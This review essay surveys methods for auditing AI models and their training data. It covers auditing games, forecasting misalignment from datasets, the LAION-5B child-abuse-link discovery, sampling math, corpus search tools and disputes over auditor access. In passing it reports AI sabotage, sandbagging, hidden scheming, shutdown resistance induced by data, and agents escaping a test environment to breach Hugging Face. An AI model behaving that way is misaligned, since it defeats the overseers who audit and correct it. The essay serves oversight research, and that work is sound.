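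An auditor may need neither the training data nor the weights to catch a model that misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who reviewed transcripts from an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because they missed clear evidence in single transcripts among about 2,100.

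Success rates from these games poorly predict how often audits of commercial models would succeed. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box auditors did much better on models that often mentioned their planted bias while reasoning, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers had built the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, warns that its ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

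### Auditing with only the data

Other researchers have tested what an auditor can predict from training data before anyone trains a model on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced 6,575 small datasets. They read like ordinary post-training examples but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

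The researchers showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random guess was right half the time.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was designed to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
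| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86% slightly overstates how well the AI model did, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. But Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so auditors should do better on ordinary data. They might also be better at noticing that a dataset is risky than at naming the risk.

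A regulator would more often ask whether a given dataset will make a given model worse in a specific way. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 such questions for *Alignment Forecasting*, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failures such as deception. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data did little better than guessing, with AUC scores from 0.48 to 0.65. The researchers then built a forecaster in which an AI agent investigates the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A formula combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how the model behaved before fine-tuning. The forecaster's AUC was 0.80, and it was right about 70% of the time on a test set in which half the models had got worse.

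That would be good enough to decide which models to inspect first, but a weak basis for approving one without inspection. The forecaster also needs more than the data, since someone has to query the model before it is fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues suggest using forecasts under proposals such as Plan A, in which developers would publish their training data but not their weights. This is close to the substitution claim, and their results are probably the best current measure of how well substitution would work for misaligned behaviour.

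*From Data to Behavior* (2026) is more pessimistic, holding that neither people nor frontier models can effectively spot the signals in training data that cause unintended behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% does not necessarily contradict this, because the model chose from a list of eight behaviours, and an auditor would have no such list. These datasets were also small enough for an auditor to read in full, at about 1,000 examples or fewer each, while the invented corpus has nearly nine billion documents.

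### What a whole corpus reveals

Auditors can answer some questions far better with the training data than with the model. LAION-5B, released by a German non-profit in 2022, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

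Thiel was able to search the dataset without looking at the images. He began with those that LAION's published scores rated as likely to be unsafe. He then used software to compare them with fingerprints of known abuse material, and searched for other images that closely resembled the matches. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Models already trained on the old version remained in circulation.

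Querying an image generator could not have established that LAION-5B linked to images of child sexual abuse. Deliberately producing such images is illegal in many countries, and a generator that produced one might have combined innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. A provenance record that only named LAION-5B would not have revealed the problem either, but once Thiel had examined the dataset, the name was enough to identify other affected models. Casper and colleagues cite Thiel's discovery as a reason to give auditors the data itself.

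Thiel would almost certainly have found nothing by checking a few thousand random entries. If a share p of the documents is bad, each random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad document is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Bad documents | Chance of finding one in 3,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
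| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 3,226 in 5.85 billion (LAION-5B) | 0.17% | 5.4 million |
| 250 in 12 billion (planted documents) | 0.006% | 144 million |

By the same formula, an auditor who draws 3,000 documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. The invented corpus could still contain nearly nine million bad documents. Random checks like those China requires can therefore show that a corpus is mostly acceptable, but not that it lacks something rare.

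A search improves the odds by narrowing the pool. Suppose a classifier flags a million suspicious documents, including 200 of the 250 planted ones. One in 5,000 flagged documents is then planted, so an auditor who reads 3,000 of them at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one, and an auditor who reads 15,000 has a 95% chance. This works only if the auditor has some idea of what to look for.

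Researchers have built tools for searching corpora of this size. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and colleagues counted and searched the contents of ten large datasets and found that about half the documents in one popular text corpus were duplicates and that several corpora contained benchmark questions. Infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024, can count any phrase in trillions of tokens almost instantly. It stores a list of every token's position, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the positions of all copies of a phrase are next to each other. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 44 comparisons are enough to find a phrase in 12 trillion tokens. The index takes about seven bytes per token, or 84 terabytes for the invented corpus, a modest amount of storage for a company that can train such a model.

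OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, connects a search of this kind to a model. A user selects an answer from one of the institute's models, and within seconds the tool highlights long passages that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. An auditor who got a worrying answer about a pathogen could see whether the model was repeating a paper that the filter had missed. The tool does not find paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. An auditor also needs access to both the model and its training data to use the tool.

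### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues make the most developed case for giving auditors access to both the data and the model. Querying a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. White-box access helps because an auditor can search systematically for inputs that cause failures. But in their comparison of auditing methods, even full access to the weights doesn't let an auditor evaluate the data. That requires the data itself or documentation, and neither of these lets an auditor query or retrain the model.

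They also give examples of how facts about the data can help auditors choose tests. If an unrepresentative group of people labelled the data, an auditor knows which social biases to test for. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that automates this kind of work. It reads a fine-tuning dataset, or summaries that cover every example, and questions the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. If it finds a suspicious instruction, it can give the model that instruction and rerun a safety test. The agent needs the dataset to find the instruction without guessing, and it needs the model to check whether the instruction works.

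Developers' main objection is that access could leak trade secrets or the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality agreements would add legal penalties for leaks. The researchers argue that these measures can reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees.

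Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets that fit into a few sentences. Training data is the main example of the first kind, and a developer can protect it by limiting how much data leaves its machines. The second kind includes facts such as where a company gets its data for reinforcement learning, and no technical control can make an auditor forget them. This complicates the case for provenance records, because a good record contains many secrets of the second kind. A developer might therefore find it safer to let an auditor search a corpus on the developer's computers than to hand over two pages listing the sources and the mixture.

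Cost is another objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that its lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level, they rely mainly on direct evidence but can't detect a training run the company never mentioned. Detecting large undisclosed runs requires the third level, which the report considers very difficult today. If a company refuses access without good reason, the report says auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

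Apollo Research wants outsiders to inspect training data for a different reason. A model that schemes, or secretly pursues its own goals, might show signs of this midway through training and later learn to hide them, so tests of the finished model would not detect it. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders examine fine-tuning datasets, the tasks and reward models used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks. The attempts could show whether training had repeatedly rewarded scheming. Developers would also document what they changed when something went wrong, producing something close to the log needed to answer Orr's objection.

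To limit the risk, a developer could start with an old training run, or with only the data used between two saved versions of a model that behave differently. The developer could also run the inspector's search itself and return only the scores, although Apollo expects that inspectors would need to see some raw data to write good searches. Inspectors could work during training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It admits that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access.

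Developers and auditors might negotiate more easily if they knew how much of one resource could replace another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for access to a model's internal values, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis model. More queries and a larger analysis model helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. They did not test training data or documentation, but they say that others could add documentation to the method. Doing so would measure how much access a provenance record can replace, and for which risks.

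Auditors often get much less than any of these proposals recommend. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again.
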